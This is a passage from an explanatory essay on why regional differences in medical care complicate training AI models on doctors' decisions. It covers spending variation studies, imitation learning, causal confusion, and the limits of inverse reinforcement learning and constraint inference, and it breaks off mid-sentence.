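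David Cutler, who led the vignette study of cowboys and comforters, replied that Sheiner's estimated effect of diabetes was too large to be the cost of the disease itself. At most, older people with a history of diabetes cost about twice as much as others. Raising the diabetes rate from 6% to 12% would therefore increase average spending by less than 6%, but Sheiner estimates an increase of almost 40%. The diabetes rate must therefore stand in for something else. Sheiner thinks this is mostly unmeasured illness, while Cutler thinks it is more likely to be the way doctors practise. He noted that at one emergency department, the share of patients with a headache and no injury who got a head scan ranged from 21% to 60% between physicians. That range is hard to explain by illness, but differences between colleagues could average out and leave no difference between regions.

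Douglas Staiger, another economist, objected that the correlation between diabetes and spending can't show how much of the spending diabetes causes. If sicker states also have less efficient hospitals, diabetes will predict spending even when it causes little of it. Staiger pointed to care that should hardly depend on patients' health, such as giving aspirin after a heart attack. Its use also varied widely between regions and hospitals, and was correlated with the population's income and race. Sheiner accepts that doctors' practice styles could explain the results, but thinks a style so closely tied to a population's health would be hard to change.

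Measuring illness by the diagnoses in billing records can overstate how much of the variation comes from patients' health. Doctors who test more also find more disease, so their patients look sicker on paper. Skinner and Fisher raised this objection in 2010 to an analysis by MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It also applies to a 2013 study by James Reschovsky and colleagues, which used such records and attributed 75% to 85% of the variation to health. Finkelstein and colleagues measured this effect by tracking how people's recorded diagnoses changed when they moved. They estimated that about half of the regional variation in recorded illness came from the place rather than the patient. After they corrected for this, the share of the gap in use that health appeared to explain fell from 44–79%, depending on the measure, to 22–37%.

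The corrected range fits the Dartmouth group's figure of about 30% for health. But patients' total share in the main analysis was 47%, so preferences or unrecorded illness must account for the rest. Sheiner's much higher figure is harder to accept as a measure of patients' needs, because movers' use of care changes too much when they move. If sick regions also develop more intensive medicine, an analysis of state averages will attribute the effects of both to health. That would explain why the diabetes rate predicts spending so well, but not whether the intensive medicine was worth having.

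### Does heavier use help?

Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending. Part 2*, examined whether patients benefited in regions that provided more care. They followed 614,503 patients with hip fractures, 195,429 with colorectal cancer and 159,393 with heart attacks, along with 18,190 people from a general survey of Medicare patients. They classified the regions by spending on people near the end of life. Such people are very ill everywhere, so differences in spending on them should mostly reflect how intensively local doctors and hospitals treat them.

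Patients in the higher-spending regions received about 60% more care, though their health at the start was similar, and they didn't live longer. For each 10% increase in regional spending, the risk of death within five years rose by a relative 0.3% after a hip fracture, 1.2% with colorectal cancer and 0.7% after a heart attack. The increase for hip fractures could easily be chance, but the margin of error includes a reduction of at most about 0.1%. People in higher-spending regions also lost their ability to manage daily life at the same rate as people elsewhere, and they were not consistently more satisfied.

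These results make it unlikely that the extra care helped patients much on average, unless patients in high-spending regions were sicker in ways the records missed. Hidden illness would raise deaths and hide any benefit from the care. The later finding that place effects are higher in sicker regions makes this a serious worry.

*Measuring Returns to Hospital Care* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2015) avoids most of the bias from differences between patients by comparing neighbours. When someone calls an ambulance, the company that responds may depend almost entirely on which one is available, and different companies tend to take patients to different hospitals. Two people on the same street with the same emergency can therefore go to hospitals with very different costs. The ambulance company serves as an instrumental variable, because it affects which hospital a patient goes to but should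 affect survival only through that choice. The paper applies this design to Medicare data from 2002 to 2010, and uses the boundaries between ambulance districts in New York State for a second comparison.

Patients who reached higher-cost hospitals were more likely to survive. An increase of one standard deviation in Medicare's payments, a typical difference between hospitals, lowered mortality by four percentage points, or about 10%. Doyle and colleagues estimated a cost of about $80,000 for each patient who gained at least a year of life. The extra care helped, but whether it was low-value depends on what a society will pay for that year. The earlier version of the study, *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2012), attributed much of the effect to the number of procedures hospitals performed and found smaller gains at hospitals that already performed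 many.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of regions, but it covers only emergency patients, for whom an hour's delay or a missing specialist can be fatal. Skinner and Fisher had already argued that the effect of spending depends on what the money buys. They found that most of the additional spending in expensive regions went on hospital time, specialist visits and tests that doctors could have chosen not to order. A fourth visit to a cardiologist in a year is unlikely to do as much good as a prompt procedure during a heart attack. Both studies can be right if high-spending regions buy a great deal of optional care and only some urgent care.

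Later work by Doyle's group supports the same conclusion. In the discussion of Sheiner's paper, Orszag described an analysis that added the care patients received after leaving hospital, such as nursing and rehabilitation. Higher spending on the initial emergency was associated with better survival, but higher spending afterwards was associated with worse survival. The two cancelled out in total spending, so a hospital's total cost per patient is a poor guide to whether its patients receive the care that helps them.

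### What this means for training data

Suppose a developer trains a model on records from the two invented regions, using each patient's yearly spending as the label for how much care they need. The average label is $4,000 higher in the second region. If the developer treats this gap as error and subtracts each region's average, the subtraction also removes the $2,000 that comes from real differences between patients. If the developer treats the whole gap as need, the model's estimates of need for patients in the second region include $2,000 of care that they would not have received in the first.

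Removing half of the regional difference would not solve the problem, because the share due to place varies by type of care. The right fraction to remove for emergency visits would be far too small for blood tests, where patients account for only 9% of the difference. Some of the extra care due to place may also have saved lives, as it did for people whose ambulance took them to a more intensive hospital. If so, a developer who removed every effect of place would teach the model to withhold some useful treatment as well as useless treatment.

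Adding medical detail to the records helps less than it might seem. A woman in a high-use region sees more doctors and has more tests, so her record is likely to list more diagnoses than that of an equally ill woman elsewhere. The model would predict more care for her on apparently medical grounds, even if the developer had deleted every mention of where she lived.

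## What does a model trained to copy expert decisions learn?

Yearly spending is a poor label for need, so a developer might instead use imitation learning, with doctors' decisions as the labels. Emergency departments, for example, record an admission decision for every visit.

### What imitation learning estimates

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes imitation learning as an optimisation problem:

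π̂ = arg min_π KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the records, the probability that doctors gave each treatment T to a patient with recorded characteristics X. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they match. Training adjusts the policy π to be as close as possible to π₀. With enough data and a flexible enough model, π matches how often doctors made each decision for patients with a given record. If doctors prescribed a drug to 70% of patients with a certain record, the model assigns a 70% probability to prescribing it to such patients.

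Finding the best treatment for the patient is a different problem:

π* = arg max_π E_π[U(T, X)]

U is the patient's utility, which covers the good and harm a treatment does and how much the patient cares about each. E_π[U(T, X)] is the average utility if doctors followed policy π. It is based on what would happen if a doctor gave the treatment, as in a randomised trial, rather than what happened to patients who received it in ordinary practice. U does not appear in the imitation formula.

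Weisenthal illustrates the difference with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes but can cause side effects such as muscle disease. If doctors in a medical community prescribed statins based on cholesterol levels alone, a model that copied them would learn that rule, whether or not their patients later had heart attacks or side effects, or even lower cholesterol. Deleting every later outcome from the records would not change the model. The best policy might differ from the doctors' rule, for example by withholding statins from someone who would find the side effects worse than a small risk of a heart attack.

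If doctors prescribe statins according to sound trials, a model that copies them will usually give sound advice, and Weisenthal accepts that departing from standard practice also has risks. But the model is trained to match doctors' decisions in the same way whether they were following trials or filling empty beds.

The training objective is also the same when the records are text. A developer could give a language model the first part of a doctor's note, with the patient's history and test results, and train it to write the treatment plan. Weisenthal warns that such a model would use medical vocabulary fluently and might appear to reason from evidence, but would only be predicting the plan a doctor would have written. A doctor who admits someone partly because the ward is half empty may write down only the medical reasons. The model would then learn to give medical reasons for a supply-driven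 decision.

### Two hospitals with the same patients

In an invented example, 40% of patients at both hospital A and hospital B have high need, and admission lowers their risk of death by four percentage points. The other 60% have low need and gain nothing from admission. Hospital A has many beds and admits 90% of its high-need patients and 60% of its low-need patients. Hospital B has few beds and admits 80% of its high-need patients and 20% of its low-need patients. The records show each patient's level of need, but not which hospital the patient went to.

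If each hospital supplies half of the records, the model gives a low-need patient this probability of admission:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

If A supplies three times as many records as B, the probability rises:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

If the developer adds a column naming the hospital, the model predicts a 60% chance of admission for a low-need patient at hospital A and a 20% chance at hospital B, even though the benefit of admission is zero in both cases.

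Training does not push these numbers towards zero, because the usual training penalty depends only on the doctors' decisions. For each record, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the doctor did. If doctors admitted 40% of low-need patients and the model predicts a probability p, the average penalty is:

−0.4 ln p − 0.6 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.67. A model that gave low-need patients a 1% chance of admission would be much closer to the policy that serves them best, but its penalty would be 1.85. Training would therefore raise that chance toward 40%.

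The pooled model also learns to withhold useful care. When trained on equal numbers of records from each source, it gives high-need patients an 85% chance of admission, although all of them would benefit.

A hospital could follow the model's probabilities literally, admitting a random 40% of low-need patients. More often, software would recommend whichever decision is likelier, so it would recommend admission whenever the probability is above 50%. The results for 1,000 patients differ greatly:

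| Policy | High-need patients admitted (of 400) | Low-need patients admitted (of 600) | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's doctors | 360 | 360 | 14.4 |
| Hospital B's doctors | 320 | 120 | 12.8 |
| Copied probabilities, equal records | 340 | 240 | 13.6 |
| Copied probabilities, three times as many records from A | 350 | 300 | 14.0 |
| Likeliest decision, equal records | 400 | 0 | 16.0 |
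| Likeliest decision, four times as many records from A | 400 | 600 | 16.0 |

When the two hospitals supply equal numbers of records, a model that picks the most likely decision recommends admitting every high-need patient and no low-need patient. If admission has any cost, this is the best possible policy, and it is better than either hospital's. But once A supplies more than three-quarters of the records, the probability of admission for low-need patients passes 50%, and the model recommends admitting them all. A model that uses the hospital's name would also recommend admitting every low-need patient at A, although A itself admits only 60% of them.

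As with the extra diagnoses in high-use regions, other columns can reveal the hospital even when its name is left out. Suppose A's staff do a certain blood test on 80% of arriving patients and B's staff on 20%, regardless of need. If both hospitals contribute the same number of records, a patient who had the test has an 80% chance of having gone to A. The test therefore changes the model's recommendation for a low-need patient, whose predicted chance of admission is 52% with the test (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%) and 28% without it.

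Some newer systems, called world models, generate a patient's future record event by event instead of predicting one decision. Many of these events are decisions, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a scan. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, points out that the recorded future mixes the course of the disease with access to care, coding practice and clinicians' behaviour. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a model that simulates queues and bed use. Its developers state that it learned associations under past care practices, not causal effects, and they don't use it to estimate how delays affect survival. Predicting usual practice makes sense for planning beds, but it is a weaker basis for advice about a patient.

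### Moving the model to a hospital with different capacity

A model trained only at hospital A predicts 720 admissions per 1,000 patients, but doctors at hospital B would admit 440, so the model overestimates B's admissions by 280. If B followed the predictions as advice, it would need 280 beds it doesn't have, 240 of them for patients who would gain nothing from admission. A model trained at B and used at A would predict too few admissions, and following it would send home 40 high-need patients whom A's doctors would have admitted.

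Capacity can also change within one hospital. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) trained models on 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals between 2015 and 2022. The inputs included age, vital signs, past illnesses and the number of arrivals in the previous hour, but not the number of free beds. They trained the main model on visits from all eight years. They trained a second model only on visits from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on visits from 2022.

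The second model ranked patients almost as well as the main one. Its AUC, the chance that it ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one, was 0.853, compared with 0.861 for the main model. But it predicted too many admissions, including for 20% of discharged patients, compared with 14% for the main model. Dave and colleagues think that capacity constraints during the COVID-19 pandemic probably made admission criteria stricter, while the model had learned the older, looser ones.

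This explanation fits the numbers, since a stricter threshold would change how many patients doctors admit but not, by much, which patients are sickest. It is still a guess, because the researchers didn't measure capacity, and the pandemic also changed which patients came to hospital. They prefer the main model's test because it represents every period fairly, but a test on the same years as the training data can't show that a model has learned a threshold that will later change.

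Other developers leave the admission threshold to each hospital. *Development of a Triage-Level Predictive Model for Hospitalization in the Emergency Department* gives no threshold because the right one may depend on how crowded the wards are, what patients prefer and what care is available outside hospital. Local adjustment can match the number of predicted admissions to the number of beds, but it does not show which patients benefit from admission.

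### Causal confusion

A model can also reproduce experts' decisions by relying on something that played no part in them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show the dashboard, the model can learn to brake when the brake light is on. The light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, but it comes on only after someone brakes, so on the road the model fails to brake for a pedestrian. A model trained on the same recordings with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the view of the road, and drives better.

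The researchers showed the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's inputs. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the model without it on recordings neither had trained on, but it scored fewer points when it played. They also cite other researchers' driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a model that received the car's past positions predicted the human driver better than one that did not, but drove only about half as far.

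In a medical example, staff might order a ward meal after a doctor decides to admit a patient. The order would predict admission almost perfectly in old records, but it would not exist yet when the model has to advise the doctor. Testing on more old records would not reveal the problem.

de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then look for the subset that really influences the expert. They do this either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the candidate policies act and measuring how well each performs. In two of the simple control tasks, letting the policies act identified the right inputs after tens of trials.

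This would remove the ward meal and the blood test that gave away the hospital, since neither causes a doctor to admit anyone. It would correctly keep the number of free beds as an input, because some doctors would decide differently about the same patient on a quiet day and on a full one. Testing policies by letting them act could favour one that ignores beds, if performance were measured by benefit to patients, but that would mean trying out unproven policies on them.

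In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion a persistent hazard of imitation learning and point out that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. They studied a small module that learns from a human operator to correct a robot's planned movements. They prove that if the module receives the planned movement as an input, it has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch instead of a small correction. They solved this by withholding that input.

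One way to look for the inputs that matter is to compare hospitals. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) train a model on decisions from several settings and try to keep only the information that is related to the decision in the same way everywhere. This should make the model less likely to rely on accidental clues that differ between hospitals. However, the method assumes that experts follow the same rule in every setting and that the records contain everything that affects their decisions.

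Hospitals A and B break the first assumption because they admit 60% and 20% of equally needy patients, respectively. If the records omit the number of free beds, the second assumption fails too. Adding that number could satisfy both assumptions, since doctors at both hospitals might follow one rule based on illness and free beds. The model would then learn the doctors' behaviour more accurately, but its decisions would still depend on the supply of beds.

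### Do errors cancel out across many experts?

A model usually learns from many doctors, and averaging their decisions might remove the peculiarities of any one of them, but averaging alone does not make the model better than its teachers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model trained equally on several experts, if it reproduces their probabilities exactly, performs only as well as they do on average, so it cannot outperform the best of them. In the table above, when hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of records, the copied probabilities fall exactly halfway between those of the two hospitals.

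A model that chooses the most likely action can outperform the people it copies, because its choice works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained models on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When a model almost always chose its most likely move, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the good move often gets the most votes. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them, and the researchers suspect that these players' moves were too alike.

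*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each expert had 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers add that real people often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

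Pooling doctors' decisions can cancel one doctor's unusual enthusiasm for admission, but it amplifies a fee, a surplus of beds or a belief that pushes most doctors in the same direction. Suppose 101 doctors decide independently about the same low-need patient, each with a 40% chance of admitting her. A majority will vote for admission about 2% of the time. If spare beds raise each doctor's chance to 60%, a majority will vote for admission about 98% of the time. Most cardiologists in Cutler and colleagues' vignette study would usually have recommended a defibrillator against the guidelines, so a model that copied their majority view would recommend it every time.

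Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform the experts it copies. If experts write mostly about what they know best, more of the training examples on each topic come from experts who know it well. For this to work with two experts, each has to supply relatively more of the examples on which they perform better. Medical records don't reliably meet this condition, because a large hospital supplies many records of every kind of patient it sees, including those it tends to admit unnecessarily.

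In *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026) trained ten kinds of model to predict hospital admission, using 186,094 visits to an emergency department in Phoenix, Arizona, and tested them on 58,151 later visits. Admission rates ranged from 24% to 51% among doctors and other clinicians with at least 100 visits, and from 24% to 40% among those with at least 1,000. Yet including the clinician's identity as an input changed the models' AUC by no more than 0.003.

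Brown and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' rates differed because their patients differed. The evidence for this is weak, and they also report that the department usually assigned clinicians according to staffing and patient flow, not severity of illness, which makes large differences between their patients less likely. The AUC depends heavily on clear cases that any clinician would decide the same way, and the researchers accept that differences in practice may affect only borderline patients. The result still suggests that individual habits add little to overall prediction in this department. It can't show how much the hospital's supply of beds matters, because it was the same for all the clinicians.

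Agreement among experts does not always mean they are right. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) designed a method that relies on experts' decisions where they seem to agree. They warn that experts can also agree because they share mistaken beliefs or biases, and that the recorded data alone cannot rule this out.

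### What experts know that the record leaves out

The best reason to copy experts is that they can observe things nobody writes down. A doctor can see that a patient is pale, or hear that there is nobody at home to help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found evidence of such knowledge at an American hotline for reports of child abuse. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove a child from the home. The hotline's workers treated some cases as high-risk when these models did not, because a child can be in danger and need help without needing to be removed. A model trained only on removals would miss this part of the workers' judgement.

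Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for hidden knowledge in emergency doctors' decisions about 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about such patients, including blood pressure, pulse and sex. The researchers sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups that each contained only patients who matched on all nine. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

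Even within these groups, doctors tended to admit the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. No model that uses only the nine facts could have told those patients apart, so the doctors must have used other information. Many groups contained only a few patients, but a second analysis with larger groups gave a similar result. A full medical record also contains far more than nine facts, so a model with more data might recover some of what the doctors noticed.

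The same doctors admitted 86% of all patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. They admitted 99% of those who did and 76% of those who did not, so their decisions reflected real knowledge of need, but probably other influences too. Admitting so many may have been sensible caution, since sending home someone with a dangerous bleed is a far worse mistake than keeping someone in hospital unnecessarily. Free beds or local habit may also have contributed, but Alur and colleagues did not examine them.

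A model trained to copy doctors' decisions can preserve only part of what they learn from seeing patients in person. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 40 of them look pale and sweaty, and the doctor rightly admits those 40. A model trained on these records and decisions predicts a 40% chance of admission for every patient. That rate is correct for the group and could help a hospital plan its beds, but the model can't identify the 40 patients who need one. If it recommends the most likely decision for each patient, it will recommend sending all 100 home.

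The pooled model of hospitals A and B also gave low-need patients a 40% chance of admission. Sending all of those patients home was right, because their admissions reflected spare beds, but doing the same here would deny care to every patient who needed it. Both models learned the same probability from the same kind of data, so a developer who has only the records and the decisions cannot tell which situation produced it. The developer also needs evidence about what the doctors were trying to achieve or what happened to the patients afterwards.

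## Can an expert's goals be inferred from decisions made under limits and incentives?

A doctor who sends a patient home because the ward is full may still have wanted to admit her. If developers could work out what the doctor wanted, they could train a model to serve the same goal and recommend admission when a bed is free. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer people's goals from their choices. It represents those goals as a reward function, which gives higher numbers to options that serve the goals better.

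Economists use similar methods to predict what people would do under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of car buyers in Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars heavily and changed the tax little, so past sales could not show how people would respond to a much lower tax. The researchers inferred buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes. A hospital might hope to use this approach to learn what its doctors would do with more beds or different fees.

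### From choices to goals

Most methods assume that people usually choose the better option, and that the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a standard formula for this, which for a single decision is:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ_{c′ ∈ C} exp(β · r_θ(c′))

The left side is the probability that a person chooses option c. C is the choice set, which contains all the options open to the person, and c′ stands for each in turn. θ describes the person's goals, and r_θ(c) is the reward of option c to someone with those goals. The exponential function exp turns differences in reward into ratios between probabilities. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

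For a doctor who can either admit a patient or send her home, the formula reduces to:

ln[P(admit) / P(home)] = β · [r(admit) − r(home)]

Therefore, only the difference between the two rewards can be inferred from the choices. In the earlier example, doctors admitted 60% of low-need patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B, although these patients gained nothing from admission. With β set to 1, the inferred difference in reward is +0.4 at A and −1.4 at B. If the doctors cared only about benefit, the true difference would be 0 at both.

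Here the inferred reward is only the doctors' admission rate on another scale. Rawat and Rust make the more general point that the logarithm of how often people choose an option is itself a reward that fits their behaviour perfectly. To get more than imitation learning would provide, a developer has to add information about what the doctors could have done and what influenced them.

### A full ward looks like a preference

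Freedman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. The researchers call this error choice set misspecification, meaning that the model is wrong about which options the person was choosing from.

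A full ward can cause the same error. Suppose a developer thinks a doctor is equally likely to value admission 2 units more or 2 units less than discharge for a certain kind of patient. The ward is full, and the doctor sends the patient home. If the model treats admission as an available option, the formula gives this decision a probability of 12% if the doctor prefers admission and 88% if the doctor prefers discharge. The model's estimate of the probability that the doctor prefers discharge therefore rises from 50% to 88%, and after three forced discharges it exceeds 99%. If the model had accounted for the lack of beds, the estimate would have stayed at 50%, because the doctor would have had to send the patient home under either preference.

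The error remains when the records mix full days with quiet ones. If doctors admit 90% of these patients when they have a bed, but the ward is full half the time, the records show 45% admitted. The true difference in reward between admitting and not admitting is +2.2, but the model infers −0.2, which wrongly implies that doctors prefer not to admit these patients.

Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in simulations. A simulated person crossed a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the person's goals from the route, then acted on them. The researchers compared how well the robot did with a correct list of the routes open to the person and with a wrong one. The median loss was zero for each type of error they tested, because the robot usually behaved just as well with the wrong list. When the list included every route open to the person, plus a better one the person could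 not take, the average loss was 0.23 units of reward. When the list also left out some routes the person could take, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. The person took the least bad route available, but it was the longest and had the most lava of all the routes on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route with lava. A forced discharge of a patient who needs a bed has the same structure, since going home is the worse of the two options on the model's list.

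Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the worst errors less likely. That wouldn't help when a ward is full, because the list would include admission, which wasn't an option for the doctor. The developer would need to record the number of free beds at each decision and remove admission from the list when there were none.

Habit can also shorten the list of options a person considers. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so never thought of one that avoided the lava entirely. The robot treated this as a rejection of the safer route and lost 0.67 units. Similarly, a doctor who never thinks of palliative care would appear to have considered and rejected it. These experiments used small artificial worlds, so the sizes of the losses don't apply to hospitals, but the reasoning does.

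### Payment and benefit in one reward

Knowing every option would still not separate a doctor's concern for patients from an interest in being paid. Suppose the reward for admitting a patient, compared with sending her home, is:

r = b + w · m

Here b is the benefit of admission as the doctor sees it, m is the payment for it, and w is the weight the doctor gives to payment. If the payment is always 1 unit and doctors admit 88% of a group of patients, then r is 2. The doctors may see a benefit of 2 and ignore the money, see no benefit and give the money a weight of 2, or see a harm of 1 and give the money a weight of 3. More records from the same hospital would make the estimate of r more precise, but they couldn't show how much of it comes from benefit and how much from payment.

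How the reward divides between perceived benefit and payment matters once the payment changes. Without the payment, the doctors would still admit 88% of these patients if they had always ignored the money, but 50% if they saw no benefit in admission and 27% if they thought it harmful. A model that treated the whole reward as benefit would fit the old records perfectly, but in the last case it would recommend admissions that the doctors themselves thought harmful.

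### Goals and mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that doctors know what serves their goals and mostly act on it. But a doctor who admits a patient unnecessarily may be wrong about what admission does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to tell an agent's goals from its mistakes.

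They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p, which turns a reward R into a policy, contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy completely still has to work out both p and R. One can always define a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward, so every conceivable goal is compatible with what the person does.

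A doctor's entire career could fit several different accounts of the doctor's goals equally well. The doctor might want nothing and follow fixed rules. The doctor might want only to do exactly what they do, and always succeed. Or the doctor might want to harm patients but always pick the option that serves this goal worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these absurd descriptions can't be ruled out by preferring simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any correct description has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each of the absurd ones needs only a few lines more than that. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible description also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so describing a doctor as wanting to help is hardly simpler than describing the same doctor as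 wanting to harm and failing.

They also argue that a sensible description is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it acts. This part is a conjecture, supported by the fact that people have long tried and failed to find a simple theory of human rationality. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description is short.

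People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions and say that nobody could learn them from observation alone. The result therefore doesn't rule out reward inference from medical records, but the developer has to supply such assumptions, and the records can't show whether they are right.

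### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The exponential formula is one such assumption, because it specifies how people make mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the formula tolerates many kinds of error in the assumed behaviour, whereas the assumption that people always choose the best option tolerates none. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the formula also tolerates a wrong value of β. In a single decision, assuming a β twice as large as the true one halves every inferred difference in reward but leaves the options in the same order.

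Other errors are more harmful. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very mild error in the assumed link between goals and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

When one decision affects the next, developers need a further assumption. If each discharge frees a bed for the following day, a doctor who likes discharging patients will behave just like one who wants a free bed tomorrow, although the two would behave differently in a hospital that always had spare beds. The usual solution, described in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is to fix the reward of one reference action in every situation, for example by setting the immediate reward of doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption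 is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Sending a patient home, for instance, is a poor reference action if some patients have family to look after them and others live alone.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to goals from tasks in which the goals are already known. In medicine, a researcher might start with treatments whose benefits have been established by trials, observe how doctors depart from the best choice, and use the pattern to interpret their decisions about other treatments. This would work only if doctors made the same kinds of mistakes in both cases. They may not, since a doctor might prescribe beta blockers according to the evidence but decide whom to admit according to how many beds are free.

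Asking people what they believe can also help reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand and stays in the game, either because she wants his money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter him and expects to lose. These goals are opposites, but someone who knew which outcome she expected could tell which goal she had. Cutler and colleagues' written cases gave similar information about doctors' beliefs.

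Most methods also assume that people's behaviour stays the same while researchers observe it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies people who are still learning. Researchers would need such a method to infer the goals of doctors who move to a new region, because Molitor found that cardiologists changed their practice within a year of moving.

When a method's assumptions fail, its output usually doesn't show it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't choose by the assumed rule, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be theirs.

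### Inferring the limits themselves

Some methods try to infer limits from experts' behaviour instead of asking the developer to list every one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as inferring the unstated constraints that experts respect.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and look for options that experts avoid despite their high reward. Forbidding such an option removes it from the sum in the denominator of the exponential formula, which makes the observed choices more likely. The method repeatedly adds the constraint that most raises the probability of those choices, stopping when another would make little difference.

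Researchers tested the method on 16 volunteers walking across a room. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then put an obstacle in the way and recorded the new routes. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked as blocked three squares of the floor that people could have crossed.

A developer could treat days with many free beds as the empty floor. Suppose doctors admit 90% of a group of patients on those days, but none of the ten who arrive on full days. If the doctors' goals and options were the same on full days, the chance of all ten being discharged would be one in ten billion. If admission was impossible, all ten discharges were certain, so a limit explains them far better than a run of unusual choices.

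A real ward's capacity is less rigid than an obstacle, however. Scobee and Sastry's method requires that no expert ever breaks the constraint. If staff moved a patient to make room for even one admission on a full day, the method would not find the limit. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) allows softer limits by splitting the reward into one part for the task and another that penalizes breaking constraints. A crowded ward could then count against admission without ruling it out. But the developer has to choose in advance which features belong to the task, so the method cannot show whether an influence is part of the doctor's medical aim.

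Researchers have begun to apply constraint inference to medicine. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) uses it to search for safe treatment policies. Doctors avoid dangerous doses, but they also avoid treatments that their hospital doesn't offer or that insurers don't pay for. If a treatment never appears in the records, the method needs outside knowledge to determine whether doctors avoided it because it was dangerous or because it was unavailable or not covered.

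*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method for inferring preferences and constraints from behaviour can mistake an unused option for a forbidden one. The study simulated travellers on a small grid with impassable water, where some preferred to walk on grass and others on rocks. From 20 unlabelled routes, the method inferred both sets of preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary squares that nobody had happened to visit.

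Their method treats what all experts share as a limit and what differs between them as a preference. But hospitals may differ in their limits rather than their preferences. The doctors at A and B could all want the best for their patients and differ only in how many beds they have. If B has too few beds, the method might wrongly infer that its doctors prefer not to admit patients.

### The same doctor under different conditions

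Payment and benefit become separable if researchers can observe the same doctors while fees and bed numbers change. In an invented example, one doctor sees many patients with the same low need, and the reward for admitting them is:

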